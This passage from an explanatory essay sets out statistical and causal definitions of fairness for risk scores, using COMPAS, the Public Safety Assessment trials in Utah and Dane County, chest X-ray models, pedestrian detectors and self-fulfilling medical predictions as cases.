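| Demographic parity | The share of people flagged | "It marks more of us as dangerous" | Fails, 59% against 35% |
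| Equal error rates | The false positive rate and the false negative rate | "Those of us who stay out of trouble get flagged more often" | Fails |
| Equal positive predictive value | The share of flagged people who reoffend | "A high-risk label is wrong more often for us" | Roughly passes |
| Calibration within groups | The share who reoffend at each score | "The same score overstates our risk" | Roughly passes by race, fails by sex |
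| Individual fairness | Compares pairs of people, not groups | "Someone just like me was treated better" | Depends on a definition of "just like me" |

Demographic parity is the easiest to check because it doesn't depend on what people go on to do, but this is also its weakness. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) points out that a lender could satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from another, as long as the acceptance rates match. A perfect predictor would also violate demographic parity whenever the groups' base rates differ.

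COMPAS does worse on calibration when the groups are men and women. Among people it rated high-risk, 61% of men but only 48% of women were arrested again within two years. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) found that women with a score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five. Northpointe sells a separate version for women, which Broward County didn't use. Whether a tool passes a calibration test can therefore depend on which groups are compared. The original dispute was about Black and white defendants, and *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) tests a widely used pretrial tool on Hispanic defendants, who had received far less attention.

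Individual fairness comes from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*. Their condition is

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Let x and y be two people, and let d(x, y) measure, from 0 to 1, how much they differ in ways relevant to the decision. M(x) is the set of probabilities of each outcome for person x, such as a 30% chance of detention, and D measures how far apart two such sets are. If the only outcomes are detention and release, D is the difference between the two people's chances of detention. If d(x, y) is 0.05 for two defendants, their chances of detention may differ by at most five percentage points.

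Any fixed threshold breaks this rule. If a court detains everyone with a risk of 25% or more, it releases a defendant at 24% and detains one at 26%, though their risks hardly differ. To obey the rule, the court would have to let the chance of detention rise gradually with risk. That means deciding by lottery for people in the middle, which few judges would want to explain to a defendant.

Choosing the similarity metric d is harder. Dwork and colleagues expect a regulator or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and want it to be public and open to revision. But whoever proposes it would have to decide how similar a man with one arrest in a heavily policed district is to a man with none in a quiet suburb, which requires first settling much of the argument about fairness.

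### Why the two sides could not both be satisfied

Chouldechova showed that the gap in error rates follows from the property Northpointe was defending. Suppose a group has n people and a base rate p, the fraction who reoffend, where "reoffend" means having a new arrest.

1. The group contains pn people who reoffend. The score flags a share 1 − FNR of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. The number of true positives is therefore TP = (1 − FNR)pn.
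2. The positive predictive value is PPV = TP/(TP + FP), where FP is the number of false positives. Rearranging gives FP = TP × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
3. The false positive rate is FP divided by the (1 − p)n people who don't reoffend.

Putting the first two lines into the third gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the only thing left to differ is p/(1 − p), so the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate. Suppose that PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.35 in two groups of 3,000 people, with base rates of 50% and 40%:

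| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 40% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 1,500 | 1,200 |
| of whom flagged (65%) | 975 | 780 |
| False positives (40% of everyone flagged) | 650 | 520 |
| People who don't reoffend | 1,500 | 1,800 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |

Nobody has to intend this gap, and no better choice of questions removes it while the other three numbers stay as they are.

The formula also shows how much of the Broward gap the base rates could account for. Across all defendants, COMPAS had a PPV of 61% and an FNR of 37%. If both groups had had those figures, the false positive rates would have been 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants, a gap of 16 percentage points. ProPublica found a gap of 21 points. The rest arises because the tool also missed a larger share of the white defendants who had a new arrest, which was not a necessary result of the base rates.

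A developer can still make two of the three quantities equal. For example, PPV and the false positive rates can match if the false negative rates differ. In Broward County, according to Chouldechova, the tool would then have to miss about 70% of Black reoffenders. She thinks it may sometimes be better to let PPV vary so that both error rates can match.

### The conflict in the scores themselves

Chouldechova's formula applies once someone has chosen a threshold. A court could hope to avoid the problem by giving judges the full score. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that this doesn't help. They consider three conditions:

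- calibration within groups, in the strict sense that of the people in either group with a score of 20%, 20% reoffend
- the same average score, in both groups, for people who reoffend
- the same average score, in both groups, for people who don't

The theorem states that a score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if the groups have equal base rates.

The reason takes only a few lines. Let x be the average score of the people who reoffend and y the average score of those who don't. If the score is calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate p, so

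p = px + (1 − p)y

which is the same as

p(1 − x) = (1 − p)y

The second and third conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. For given values of x and y, only one value of p satisfies this equation, so the base rates must be equal. The exception is x = 1 and y = 0, which makes both sides zero for any p. Everyone who reoffends then has a score of 100% and everyone else has a score of zero.

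Suppose again that the base rates are 50% and 40%, and that people who reoffend have an average score of 60% in both groups. The people who don't reoffend must then average 40% in the first group and 27% in the second.

Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or predictions are nearly perfect. The theorem covers any way of assigning the scores, including a judge's own estimates. The conditions would therefore still conflict if people replaced the software, and the conflict would be harder to measure.

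The theorem does not determine which condition to give up. The main proposals are to apply one threshold to everyone, to equalise error rates, and to distrust the records that all these calculations use.

### One threshold for everybody

Corbett-Davies and Goel propose estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and then treating people with the same risk alike. Detention is worthwhile when the risk is at least the harm of detaining someone divided by the benefit of preventing a crime. If society would detain up to four people to prevent one violent crime, the threshold is 25%. A doctor makes the same kind of calculation before treating a patient.

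One argument is that differences in error rates mostly reflect how risk is spread within each group. In an invented example, every defendant has a risk of either 40% or 10%, the score is exactly right for each of them, and the court detains those with a risk above 25%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants at 40% risk, all detained | 500 | 200 |
| Defendants at 10% risk, all released | 500 | 800 |
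| False positive rate | 300/750 = 40% | 120/840 = 14% |
| False negative rate | 50/250 = 20% | 80/160 = 50% |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 40% |

The court has applied the same standard to everyone, yet group A's false positive rate is almost three times group B's. Suppose prosecutors then begin charging people in group A with minor offences, which brings in 500 more defendants, all at 10% risk. The court releases them, and group A's false positive rate falls from 40% to 25%. Everyone the court wrongly detained is still detained, and group A is arguably worse off. Corbett-Davies and Goel use a case like this to warn against treating the false positive rate as a measure of a group's welfare.

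In the Broward data, 21% of Black defendants had a new arrest for a violent offence, compared with 12% of white defendants. If the starting threshold is 25%, the best way to equalise the false positive rates would be to use thresholds of 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. A white defendant with a 20% risk would then go to jail, while a Black defendant with a 30% risk would go home. (The paper prints the two thresholds the other way round. This must be a slip, because a lower threshold means more detention and the paper says that white defendants would face the stricter standard.)

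This is a strong argument against inferring bias directly from a gap in error rates, but it depends on several assumptions, including that the estimated risks are right and that detention does the same harm to everyone. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that detaining Black defendants may do more harm to society, which could justify separate thresholds.

The result also depends on what the developer chooses to measure. Suppose the score in the example ignored everything except group membership. It would rate everyone in group A at 25% and everyone in group B at 16%. Both figures are perfectly calibrated, but a court that detains people at 25% or above would detain all of group A and none of group B. Lenders once did something similar when they judged applicants by their neighbourhood, a practice known as redlining. A specification that requires calibration therefore also needs to require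 that the developer use the relevant information available.

### Equal error rates

Hardt and colleagues propose a criterion called equalised odds. It requires that people who reoffend have the same chance of being flagged in every group, and that the same holds for people who don't reoffend. A weaker version, equal opportunity, applies only to people with the good outcome. In a court, these are the defendants who would not reoffend, so equal opportunity means equal false positive rates across groups.

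A perfect predictor always satisfies equalised odds but may not satisfy demographic parity. Hardt and colleagues also think equalised odds puts the burden of poor predictions in the right place. When a score doesn't distinguish the harmless members of a group from the dangerous ones, the harmless ones normally bear that burden. If the error rates must match across groups, the institution bears it through worse decisions, which gives it a reason to collect better information.

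Their method keeps the trained model and changes how the institution uses its score, with different thresholds for different groups and sometimes a lottery. In the example above, the court could randomly release about a quarter of group A's high-risk defendants and randomly detain about 18% of group B's low-risk defendants. Both groups would then have a false positive rate of 29% and a false negative rate of 41%. Real scores have more than two levels, so they need less randomization, but the example shows that the criterion may require a court to release or detain some defendants by lottery.

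The incentive can also lead to worse predictions. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that their predictions of violence in Broward County were about equally good for both races, with an AUC of 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants. The higher false positive rate for Black defendants was therefore not a sign of missing information. They then made the Black defendants' scores less precise by averaging high and low risks together. When the false positive rates became equal, the AUC for Black defendants had fallen to 0.57, hardly better than guessing. Hardt and colleagues wouldn't choose that model, because they look for the most useful predictor that meets their criterion, but it would satisfy a specification that required only equal false positive rates.

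A gap in false positive rates still places a real burden on one group, even when it is poor evidence of an unequal standard. Chouldechova calculates this burden for a simple rule that gives flagged people a longer penalty. Among people who don't reoffend, the average difference in penalty between the groups is the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the two penalties. If a flag meant 12 months in jail and no flag meant none, then at the Broward rates, Black defendants who don't reoffend would spend an average of 5.4 months in jail and white ones 2.8 months. Making the penalty milder reduces this difference, as does changing the score to narrow the gap. If a flag led only to a text message before each hearing, the same gap would matter very little.

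### When the records are biased

All of these calculations treat a new arrest as a new crime. Chouldechova notes that in 2015 the US police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes, so some people whom the data counts as not reoffending probably did. If the police catch one group more often than another, a fairness test can be misleading.

Take again two districts in which 300 of every 1,000 people released reoffend, and the police catch 60% of them in one and 30% in the other. Suppose that a score treats the districts identically. In each, it flags 200 of the 300 people who reoffend and 140 of the 700 who don't. An auditor who sees only arrests would get these figures:

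| | True figure, both districts | Recorded, heavily policed | Recorded, lightly policed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value | 59% | 35% | 18% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 27% | 31% |
| False negative rate | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Share flagged | 34% | 34% | 34% |

The auditor would report that the score is unfair to the lightly policed district, where more of the flagged people seem harmless. If the developer then raised the threshold there, people in the heavily policed district would face a stricter standard for the same behaviour. The false negative rate is correct only because, in this example, the police were as likely to catch the reoffenders the score missed as those it flagged. Demographic parity is unaffected because it does not use the outcome.

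Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, conclude from this kind of bias that error rates are a bad way to measure the downsides of fairness constraints. A constraint may appear to make predictions worse when they are judged against arrests, while bringing them closer to actual offending. They also report, using causal methods on the Broward data, that race raises COMPAS scores and that common models worsen the bias in the records.

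Their point about measurement is sound, but it doesn't show which way to correct a score. They write that they know of no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate, and also that no reliable data exist on who commits crimes. If so, nobody can show that the rates are equal either. Their claim that models amplify bias is less well supported for COMPAS. They describe the Broward records as its training data, but Northpointe had already published a study of the tool's accuracy in 2009, years before the county scored these defendants. Their comparison shows more about what typical models do with such records than about COMPAS.

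Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that arrests are a biased measure, particularly for minor drug offences, and see no easy solution. They too suggest predicting violent offences instead, but the specification would then leave out most of the offences defendants get arrested for.

### What the law allows

A developer might leave group membership out of the model, an approach Corbett-Davies and Goel call anti-classification. Two people who differ only in race or sex must then get the same result. This is simple to test but guarantees little, because other facts can stand in for race or sex. It can also do harm. In many places, women reoffend less often than men with similar records, so a score that ignores sex will overstate women's risk there.

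US law treats race and sex differently here. Loomis also complained that COMPAS took his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected this argument, reasoning that including gender serves defendants as well as institutions if it makes a score more accurate. The court was ruling on due process and didn't decide whether the practice violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

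The law restricts the use of race much more tightly. Under the Fourteenth Amendment, a government policy that explicitly sorts people by race must pass the courts' strictest test. Separate detention thresholds for Black and white defendants would probably fail, as would most versions of equalised odds that rely on them. In 2018 Corbett-Davies and Goel cited university admissions as an area where some use of race was lawful, but the Supreme Court largely ended that use in 2023.

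A policy that never mentions race can still be unlawful if it has an unjustified adverse effect on a group. In 1971, the Supreme Court ruled against a power company that required a high school diploma for promotion, because the diploma had little to do with the jobs. But this rule comes mostly from statutes on matters like employment and housing, so a criminal defendant usually can't rely on it. The constitutional guarantee covers defendants, but it requires proof of a discriminatory purpose. A score that produces twice as many false positives for one race may therefore be lawful if nobody intended the difference.

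A county can still measure error rates by race, since measuring them changes nobody's treatment. It can also compare several models before adopting one, since models that predict about equally well may have different gaps in error rates between races. Choosing the one with the smallest gap uses race to select the model but not to score anybody, which is probably easier to defend in court than separate thresholds for each race.

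### A court tool in current use

Much of the research on fairness in risk scores relies on one county's records from more than a decade ago. The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, is a more current case. Judges in dozens of US jurisdictions receive its ratings when deciding whether to release someone after an arrest. It uses only a person's age and eight facts about their criminal history, so it meets the anti-classification requirement for race and sex. It rates the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest, each from one to six, and adds a warning flag for violence. Each jurisdiction has its own rules for turning these ratings into a recommendation.

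Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, report on a randomised trial in four Utah counties with 9,855 cases. Chance determined whether the judge saw the PSA. The judges decided from paper files, without a hearing, and the table shows what they did:

| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Released without cash bail, all cases | 18% | 24% |
| Not released this way, although the PSA recommended it | 53% | 46% |
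| Released this way against the PSA's recommendation | 5% | 6% |

The PSA recommended release without cash bail in about two thirds of cases. Seeing this recommendation made judges somewhat more lenient, but they still refused such release 72% of the time, compared with 80% for judges who hadn't seen it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes a trial with a similar design in Dane County, Wisconsin, between 2017 and 2019.

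Judges refuse so many recommendations that meeting a fairness requirement on the PSA alone would be little evidence of how the court treats defendants. Judges could make a balanced score unfair in practice by refusing the recommendation more often for one group, or they could correct an unbalanced score. A simple first requirement on the final decisions is that, among defendants with similar PSA ratings, judges refuse recommendations for release at similar rates across groups.

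### Fair diagnosis

In medicine, a flagged patient usually gets help, so missing someone who is ill is often the worse error. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs in under-served patient populations* (Seyyed-Kalantari et al., 2021) measured how often models trained on large public collections of chest X-rays reported nothing wrong with patients who had a recorded finding. The models made this error more often for women, Black and Hispanic patients, patients under 20 and those on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. The error rate tended to be higher still for patients in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women.

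Differences in the spread of risk could also explain part of a gap in missed diagnoses. In the earlier example, group B had less risk overall and a much higher false negative rate, although the score was perfect. Here, the differences could come from how common or how visible the diseases are in each group. Errors in the labels, which came from radiologists' reports, may also contribute to the gap.

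But a hospital can respond in ways a court can't, because further tests can usually establish whether a patient has pneumonia today, while nobody can test whether a defendant will commit a crime next year. A better model or a second scan can find more of the missed patients without withholding care from anyone else. So it is reasonable to require a minimum sensitivity in every group, and to treat a large gap between groups as a reason to investigate. Calibration can't replace these requirements, because a model can be well calibrated for the wrong target. The care-management model was about equally well calibrated for both races on cost, which it was built to predict, but it underrated Black patients' illness.

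Language models allow a more direct test, which resembles individual fairness. A researcher writes one description of a patient, changes only the patient's race, income or housing, and compares the answers. *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (Omar et al., 2025) applied this test to nine models and 1,000 emergency cases. The models recommended scans such as CT and MRI more often for patients described as having a high income. They also recommended mental health assessments more often than the cases warranted for some groups, including several categories of LGBTQIA+ patients.

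These tests produce clear violations because the symptoms are identical in each pair, but someone still has to decide which changes should make no difference. Age and sex, for example, affect the chance of many diseases, and a homeless patient may need the same scan as other patients but a different discharge plan. Changing a word in a prompt is also simpler than working out how a real patient's record would have looked if she had been of another race, as counterfactual fairness requires.

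### Fair driving

The impossibility results matter much less in driving. A pedestrian detector identifies people who are present now, rather than predicting what they will do next year. Everyone in the vehicle's path is a true case, and in good conditions a detector can come close to the perfect prediction that the theorem exempts. A specification can therefore require equal sensitivity for children and adults without giving up anything comparable to calibration.

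Current detectors don't always achieve this. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues) tested eight detectors on real street images and found that they missed children considerably more often than adults, as in the driving simulator experiment described earlier. The evidence on skin tone is less consistent. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) found lower precision for pedestrians with darker skin, while *Bias Behind the Wheel* emphasizes age most.

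Equal detection rates aren't enough, because a developer could achieve them by making the detector worse at finding adults. A requirement should set a minimum rate for every group and then limit the gap between groups. It should also specify distance and lighting. A child looks smaller to a camera than an adult at the same distance, so comparing children with adults who appear the same size in the image could hide the difference that matters for braking.

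Britain's draft safety principles include avoiding a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users, which can be read in more than one way. Suppose automated cars cut injuries per million miles from ten to four among adults and from ten to eight among children (invented figures). No group's risk has increased, so the cars seem to comply. But children, who used to face the same risk as adults, now face twice as much, and a regulator who compared the groups with each other might object. If children's injuries rose to 11 while adults' fell to four, the cars would fail on either reading, even though they had made the roads safer overall.

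This will be difficult to check from injury records, because police reports normally give a victim's age but not their skin tone, and serious injuries in any one group may be too few to compare for years. Until then, the most practical evidence is to test the detector by age, skin tone and mobility aid. These tests only measure whether the car detects people equally well, and some groups may cross at places, or in ways, that the rest of its software handles badly.

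## Specifying causal behaviour

Most of the requirements so far concern how often a model is right, and for whom. But a pedestrian detector that finds children and adults equally often may rely on the stripes of a crossing, in which case it will miss people who cross elsewhere. A prediction can also stop being true once people act on it. To rule out such failures, a specification has to cover what would happen if somebody changed something.

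*A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems* (Ganguly, Fazlija and colleagues, 2023) defines X as having a causal effect on Y if intervening from outside to change X changes the probabilities of Y. *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning* (Heyn, Mao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of birdsong and temperature. Sunrise causes both, so birdsong predicts warmth, but making birds sing does not warm the air. Researchers write P(warm | birdsong) for the chance of warmth when someone hears birds sing, and P(warm | do(birdsong)) for the chance when someone makes them sing.

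People use "causal" for at least three requirements: that a model ignore features that don't matter, that it predict the effect of an action, and that a person's race or sex not influence a decision about them. A model can meet any one of these and fail the others.

### Ignoring irrelevant features

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained models on X-rays from different hospitals. About 34% of the images from one hospital showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from another. The models could distinguish the hospitals almost perfectly, and they used the metal markers that technicians use to show left and right. In a test set with 1,000 images from each hospital, a model that flagged every image from the first hospital would find about 340 of the 350 cases without using any information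 from the lungs.

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) reports the same problem in models for detecting Covid-19. The models did very well on held-out scans from the collections they had trained on and much worse on scans from elsewhere, partly because they had learned to use markings at the edges of the images.

A developer can forbid this with a requirement called counterfactual invariance, which Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues formalised in 2021. Let x be a patient's scan, and let x′ be the scan the same patient would have had if the technician had used a different marker. The model's output f must satisfy

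f(x) = f(x′)

for every patient and every marker.

Ordinary test data can't reveal a violation, because each patient appears in them once, with one marker. A violation is a difference between the model's output on that scan and its output on the same scan with a different marker, which the data don't include. If markers correlate with disease in the test set as they did in training, a model that uses the markers will score better. Testing at a new hospital may show that something is wrong, but not which feature is responsible.

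To check the requirement directly, a tester has to produce x′, for example by painting over the marker or pasting in another one. Changing a marker is fairly easy, but changing the type of scanner is much harder because it affects the whole image. Producing x′ is easier in driving, where a simulator can move the same pedestrian from a crossing to the middle of the block without changing anything else.

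Ordinary data can partly test whether a model ignores which hospital a patient attends. If it does, patients with the same true diagnosis should get similar scores at each hospital. A large gap is a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove that the model uses the hospital, because one hospital's pneumonia patients may be sicker. A small gap doesn't prove invariance either.

Heyn and colleagues propose dealing with such features before training. In three workshops, two academic researchers and two engineers from Siemens drew a graph of causes for a system that detects cooling faults in electric motors. A broken fan blade can stop a motor from cooling properly and also make it vibrate:

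cooling fault ← broken blade → vibration

Vibration therefore predicts cooling faults, although some vibrating motors cool normally. The group used the graph to derive written requirements, including that the training data contain motors that vibrate without a cooling fault and that the model never classify on vibration alone. The graph also implies that vibration is independent of room temperature. A monitor can raise an alarm if the two become correlated, which would mean that the graph no longer fits. For X-rays, the equivalent training data requirement would be images of both healthy and diseased lungs with every kind of marker. The paper is a proposal with one demonstration, and it doesn't measure whether the resulting detector works better.

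Somebody still has to decide which features are irrelevant. Hospitals tend to use portable scanners for patients who are too ill to move, so the type of scanner predicts disease. A model that uses it will be more accurate at those hospitals. But the scanner type gives doctors no new information, and the model will fail at a hospital that uses portable scanners for everyone.

### The asthma patients

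*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) describes the best-known case of a medical model learning a dangerous rule. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat the low-risk ones at home. One model learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but hospitals had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate below that of other patients. A hospital that used the model to send them home would have taken away the treatment that was keeping them alive. The researchers noticed the rule only because they could read it in one of the simpler models.

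Making the model ignore asthma would be a poor repair, because asthma matters a great deal to someone with pneumonia. The pattern in the records was also real. Suppose that 5% of the asthma patients died under intensive care and that 25% would have died at home (invented figures). A model that predicts 5% would pass any test on held-out records from the same hospitals. It correctly estimates

P(death | asthma)

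under the usual care, but a doctor who is thinking of sending a patient home needs

P(death | asthma, do(send home))

### Predicting what an action would do

A prediction under intervention estimates what will happen if a doctor takes a stated action. Most medical risk models instead predict outcomes under whatever care patients received, and hospitals then use the predictions to change that care.

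*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) uses a hypothetical cancer centre to show how choosing treatment with a prediction model can harm patients. The centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer but wants to spare some of them the side effects, so it decides to treat only those who a model predicts will live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment, even though theirs are the tumours that respond to it.

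Suppose the centre has 500 patients with each type of tumour (the numbers are invented):

| Six-month survival | Fast-growing | Slow-growing | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's prediction | 40% | 60% | |
| Everyone gets radiotherapy | 40% | 60% | 0.60 |
| Only slow-growing tumours get it | 20% | 60% | 0.71 |

With a single yes-or-no feature, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Before the change, 300 of the 500 survivors had slow-growing tumours and 300 of the 500 patients who died had fast-growing ones, so sensitivity and specificity were both 60%. After the change, 300 of the 400 survivors had slow-growing tumours (75%) and 400 of the 600 patients who died had fast-growing ones (67%). The new policy causes 100 more deaths, yet the model's AUC rises from 60% to about 71%.

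The opposite can happen too. Suppose a model correctly divides 1,000 untreated patients into 500 with a 40% risk of a heart attack and 500 with a 20% risk. Doctors then treat the high-risk group and halve its risk. This prevents 100 heart attacks, but both groups now have the same risk, so the AUC falls from 0.62 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. A hospital that required an AUC of at least 0.6 would withdraw the model, even though it had helped doctors prevent those heart attacks.

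Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUC means in each situation:

| Whom the model selects for treatment | Care before the model | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good prognosis | Everyone treated | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good prognosis | Nobody treated | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone treated | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Nobody treated | Harm | Benefit |

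The table holds only in a very simple setting, where one yes-or-no feature determines treatment and the mix of patients stays the same. It is recommended for working out whether a model already in use did damage, not for approving new ones.

Calibration is a better check in the radiotherapy example, because it reveals that the model predicts 40% survival for patients of whom only 20% survive. But the usual response to poor calibration is to retrain the model on recent data. The retrained model would accurately predict 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, which would seem to confirm that treating these tumours is pointless.

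Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has made no difference to patients. Either doctors treated everyone as before, or their changes to treatment had no effect. A specification that requires a risk score to stay calibrated in use may therefore reject a score because it led doctors to improve treatment. A better requirement would name the treatment that each prediction assumes, such as "risk of a heart attack without medication", and check calibration against people who were treated that way.

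Self-fulfilling predictions are hardest to detect when the action is to withhold life support. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) discusses a case in which doctors predict a poor outcome for a patient in a coma and therefore withdraw treatment. The patient dies whether or not the prediction was right. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a rule that denies ECMO (a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body) to anyone with less than a 10% predicted chance of survival. If the rule excludes stem-cell transplant patients, their survival may worsen, and nobody will notice if better ECMO could later have saved them.

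*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, and looking at patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prediction. That would help, but those patients are probably unusual, because a doctor who continues treatment in such a case has often seen a hopeful sign that isn't in the record.

Developers can estimate the effects of treatments from large randomised trials, or from ordinary records if nothing unrecorded influenced both the treatment and the outcome. For the finished model, Van Amsterdam and colleagues think the best test is to give randomly selected caregivers access to it and compare their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients. They point out that the FDA's principles on monitoring devices after sale, and similar European ones, seem to focus on predictive performance,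 a measure that can't reveal the harm in their example.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Courts also have what researchers call the selective labels problem, because their records show outcomes only for the people judges release. This would do little harm if judges based their decisions only on what is in the records. But suppose judges jail people who make threats in the courtroom, and no database records the threats. The people they release will then be safer than jailed people with the same record, and a model trained on released defendants will underestimate the risk of those who were jailed.

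*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), a study of bail decisions in New York City, partly avoids the need to guess how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. It compares judges who see much the same mix of cases but differ in leniency. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The model picks ten more to jail from the lenient judge's 90, whose behaviour after release is on record, and the researcher compares the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. If fewer of the model's 80 miss court, the model chose better than the strict judge did.

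In their simulations, a model could reduce missed court dates by up to about 25% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to about 42% without more missed dates. These larger figures rely partly on estimates of whether people whom judges had jailed would have missed court if released. They also apply to a court where the model decides, whereas in practice the effect of a score also depends on the judge, as in the Utah trial of the PSA.

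### The trial in Dane County

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes another randomised trial of the PSA, which ran in Dane County, Wisconsin, from the middle of 2017 to the end of 2019. A clerk numbered the cases in sequence. For even-numbered cases only, the judge received a printout with the PSA's ratings, a recommendation and the facts behind them. In every case the judge had the police officer's sworn account, and sometimes heard about the defendant's job and family from the lawyers.

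The judge then chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets the defendant go in return for a signed promise to come back. The analysis covers 1,891 people whose cases began in the first 12 months, with a year of follow-up. These percentages come from its counts:

| | No PSA (943 cases) | PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Cash bail up to $1,000 | 14.0% | 13.7% |
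| Cash bail above $1,000 | 11.2% | 11.9% |
| Missed a court date | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New criminal activity | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New violent criminal activity | 5.2% | 6.3% |

Imai and colleagues conclude that the PSA had little overall effect. They also looked for effects on three kinds of defendant: those who would stay out of trouble if released, those who would get into trouble only if released, and those who would get into trouble whatever the judge decided. Strict conditions are useful only for the second kind, but nobody can observe who belongs to it, so this part of the analysis needs stronger assumptions. Imai and colleagues found tentative evidence that the PSA made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men whom it rated as risky, but no substantial effect on racial differences.

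In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) reanalysed a slightly updated version of the data. The judge's decision matched the PSA's recommendation in 70% of cases where the judge had not seen it and 76% where the judge had. The overall rate of cash bail hardly changed because the judge followed the PSA more often both when it recommended cash bail and when it recommended against it.

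They then asked whether the decisions were any better. Court records show when a signature bond was a mistake, because the defendant missed court, but they can't show when cash bail was needless, because nobody knows whether the defendant would have come back without it. But chance determined which cases came with a PSA, so the share of people who would come to court on a signature bond should be the same in both groups. Those people either got a signature bond and came to court, which the records show, or got cash bail needlessly. If a smaller share of the PSA group got a signature bond and came to court, a larger share must have got cash bail needlessly.

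In Imai and colleagues' published counts, 51.6% of defendants without a PSA got a signature bond and came to court, compared with 51.1% of those with one. By this reasoning, needless cash bail rose by about half a percentage point. Visible mistakes also rose, from 23.1% to 23.3%. Chance alone could easily produce differences this small. Ben-Michael and colleagues likewise found no significant improvement in the judge's decisions, although a trial of this size could easily miss a real change of a few percentage points.

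They also estimated how well the PSA would have done without a judge. No case in the trial was decided that way, so they could only calculate a range of possible results. Still, for missed court dates and violent crime, following the PSA alone would have led to significantly more mistakes than the judge made, mainly because of needless cash bail. Decisions by a large language model were also worse than the judge's.

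The two studies compared different things, so this result need not contradict the New York study. The New York study kept the number of people in jail fixed and tested whether a model could better choose whom to jail. In Dane County, by contrast, the PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge required it in about 25%. The main error count also treated needless bail and a missed court date as equally bad, which favours leniency when most people come to court. Part of the PSA's poor result may therefore come from the rule that turned its ratings into recommendations, which a county could change while keeping the ratings the same.

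Another weakness of the trial is that a judge who sees the PSA in every other case may learn how it scores people and apply that knowledge to the rest, which would make the PSA's effect look smaller than it is. Ben-Michael and colleagues assume this didn't happen, and used only each person's first case to make the assumption more plausible. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County records to simulate how changes in the way judges respond to a score could alter the measured effect. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) uses the same records to look for a better scoring rule. The PSA always gives the same recommendation for the same facts, so the trial has no examples of a judge seeing a different recommendation for those facts, and any new rule has to rely partly on assumptions.

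### Causal definitions of fairness

The statistical fairness criteria compare rates between groups without asking why the rates differ. Causal definitions ask whether race or sex influenced the decision, including indirectly. A simplified graph for a pretrial score might contain two paths, where each arrow means "affects":

race → policing of the neighbourhood → recorded arrests → score

race → poverty and schooling → offending → recorded arrests → score

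Leaving race out of the score removes neither path. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) proposed a stricter condition in *Counterfactual Fairness*. The decision about a person should be the same as it would have been if the person had belonged to another group and everything that follows from group membership had changed accordingly. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, write it as

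E[D(a′) | X] = E[D | X]

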